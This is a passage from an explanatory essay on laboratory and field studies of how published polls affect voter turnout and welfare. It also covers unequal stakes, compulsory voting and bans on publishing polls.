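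The students' beliefs explain the difference between the camps better than they explain why people voted. On average, the students put the probability of a four-to-three split at 36 per cent, far below the true figure. At 36 per cent, a vote is worth 1.8 tokens and costs 4, so nobody who believed that estimate and cared only about tokens should have voted.

Klor and Winter suggest that people assume both camps will vote at the same high rate. If everyone votes in a group split four to three, a member of the larger camp breaks a tie between the other six, while a member of the smaller camp can't change the result because the other six split four to two against her camp. The argument holds only if turnout is above one half. At the 40 per cent turnout that Klor and Winter observed, a vote would be more likely to matter in the smaller camp if both camps voted at the same rate.

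Agranov and colleagues asked participants to predict the result before each election. In the groups with polls, the predictions were fairly accurate, at least when the margin was moderate. Participants who had seen the jar voted 26 per cent of the time when they expected a clear defeat and 59 per cent when they expected a close result. In the last ten rounds, they voted 55 per cent of the time when they expected a clear victory. Risk aversion, loss aversion and regret over a wasted vote can't explain this, because in each case turnout should fall when victory looks certain. People also didn't seem to be voting for the good of the whole group. Among those who expected a landslide after the participants' poll, turnout was 34 per cent if they thought the camps were very unequal in size and 44 per cent if they thought the sizes were similar.

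Agranov and colleagues instead propose that some people enjoy voting for the winner. When the prize is $2, a model with two types of voter, one valuing this enjoyment at 11 cents and the other at 50 cents, matches 78 per cent of decisions. The two values come from the same decisions, which gives the model considerable freedom to fit them. The model also does not easily explain Klor and Winter's results for lopsided groups, where members of a camp of five or six could be almost sure of backing the winner but did not vote significantly more than their opponents.

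If this enjoyment is real, it should arguably count as welfare. Agranov and colleagues calculate that groups are significantly better off with polls when it is included. At a voting cost of 25 cents, the total rises from $11.24 without a poll to $12.20 when participants know the jar.

Großer and Schram prefer the explanation that some people, out of loyalty to their camp, follow the rule that would be best for it if all its members followed it. This predicts higher turnout in the larger camp and 50 per cent turnout when the camps are equal in size, close to what they observed. However, they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so testing it properly would require a new experiment.

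Inexperience may also play a part. According to Agranov and colleagues, Levine and Palfrey's laboratory study is the only one in which smaller camps voted at a higher rate, and the difference was small. In electorates of nine, turnout was 44 per cent in the smaller camp and 40 per cent in the larger one under one split, and 48 and 45 per cent under the other. Großer and Schram point out that these participants faced the same split in fifty consecutive rounds, which gave them time to learn that few real electorates have. Their voting costs were also private and varied from person to person.

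Data from real elections offer some evidence that polls help the leader in close races. Klor and Winter compared 143 elections for US state governor between 1990 and 2005 with polls from the week before. In races where the poll lead was under 10 points, the leader's average margin grew from 4.9 points in the poll to 6.5 in the election. In the other races, it fell from 26.6 points to 25.9. Klor and Winter acknowledge that this is only a correlation. A small lead would also grow if undecided people voted for the front-runner, even if the poll had no effect on turnout.

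### Unequal stakes and compulsory voting

Participants in all three experiments had equal stakes, so a win for the larger camp always produced the higher total payoff before voting costs. This may not hold when some people care more than others. Krishna and Morgan (2015), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, find that costly voting can then favour the utilitarian choice, because people with more at stake are willing to bear higher costs to vote.

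Suppose that of every hundred people, 60 gain 1 if A wins and 40 gain 2 if B wins. The total gain is 60 if A wins and 80 if B wins, but A wins if everyone votes. Suppose instead that voting is voluntary and its costs are spread evenly upwards from zero. If a vote for either side is equally likely to change the result, B's supporters will accept costs twice as high, so they are twice as likely to vote and B gets 80 votes for every 60 that A gets. In fact, a vote for the side that is behind is slightly more likely to change the result, which narrows B's lead. But A cannot overtake B in expected votes, because A's supporters would then have both less at stake in total than B's and a lower chance of changing the result.

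Publishing a poll that reveals the split to everyone would therefore leave B ahead in this example. The prediction that polls turn elections into coin tosses depends on equal costs, and the claim that this is harmful depends on the larger camp having more at stake in total. If a smaller camp cares much more, a poll can raise welfare by helping that camp win more often.

Another way to protect a majority from its own low turnout is to make everyone vote. Großer and Schram summarise two contributions to this debate. Tilman Börgers found in 2004 that compulsory voting lowers welfare because the extra voting costs outweigh the better result. In his model, each person is equally likely to favour either side, so there is no predictable majority for higher turnout to protect. Stefan Krasa and Mattias Polborn extended the model to allow one side to be more popular, and found that paying people to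 vote generally raises welfare if the electorate is large enough.

Whether compulsory voting is better than voluntary voting also depends on the cost of a vote. Suppose 1,000 people each prefer A with probability 0.6, everyone knows this probability, and a win is worth 1 to each supporter. If a vote costs 0.05, about 64 people vote voluntarily in the neutral equilibrium, each side wins half the time, and expected welfare is about 497. Compulsory voting almost always elects A and costs 50 in total, so expected welfare is about 550. If a vote costs 0.3, expected welfare is only about 300 under compulsory voting but almost 500 under voluntary voting. In this example, compulsory voting is better only if a vote costs less than about 0.1.

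If everyone has to vote, a poll can't affect turnout. Klor and Winter therefore suggest that policies to raise participation could offset much of the effect of polls without restricting what people may publish.

### Banning polls

Großer and Schram cite a 2002 survey in which 30 of 66 countries banned publishing polls for between a day and a month before elections. Supporters of such bans argue that interested parties can manipulate polls to influence voters, while opponents argue that bans suppress free expression. Taylor and Yildirim's result provides a different argument for a ban, which applies even if every poll is honest and accurate.

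The laboratory experiments give this argument only limited support. Information reduced welfare when the camps were equal or nearly equal in size, and otherwise did no clear harm. A ban that applied only to close elections might therefore help, but a government would need a poll to know which elections were close. Klor and Winter conclude that it is unclear in advance whether a ban would raise total welfare.

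However, they consider polls undesirable on grounds of fairness. In groups split four to three, the smaller camp received 44 per cent of total payoffs when nobody knew the split, close to its share of the group. When everyone knew the split, the smaller camp's share of payoffs fell by 23 percentage points. In theory, polls should instead help the smaller camp win. The experiment therefore gives someone who wants to protect minorities a reason to oppose polls that the equilibrium would lead them to favour.

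A short ban also leaves voters knowing more than the theory assumes. In the no-poll case, voters have no idea which side is larger, but voters under a ban remember earlier polls, past elections and months of news coverage. The ban may only make their information older. With more than two candidates, a ban can also do harm, because supporters of similar candidates may need a poll to unite behind one of them.

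Real polls are less precise than the ones in these experiments. Luxen, who models a poll as a random sample of citizens, gives the example of the UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Polls on the eve of the vote put support for remaining at 51 per cent, but 52 per cent voted to leave. Goeree and Großer argue that even a perfectly accurate poll can often predict the wrong winner, because the side that is behind responds by turning out. The three-point miss in the referendum is no evidence of this, since sampling error or late changes of mind could also have produced it.

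Pollsters who understand this response may have a reason to distort their figures. Durazzo and Turchick (2022), in *Welfare-improving misreported polls*, study a pollster who favours neither side but wants the published poll to match the result. The pollster understates the leader's support, which raises the leader's chance of winning above one half and reduces total voting costs. Welfare is higher than with an honest poll, but the gain offsets only part of the harm that polls do in the model. A ban on polls would prevent all of that harm, but only if the smaller camp turns out more, as the model predicts.
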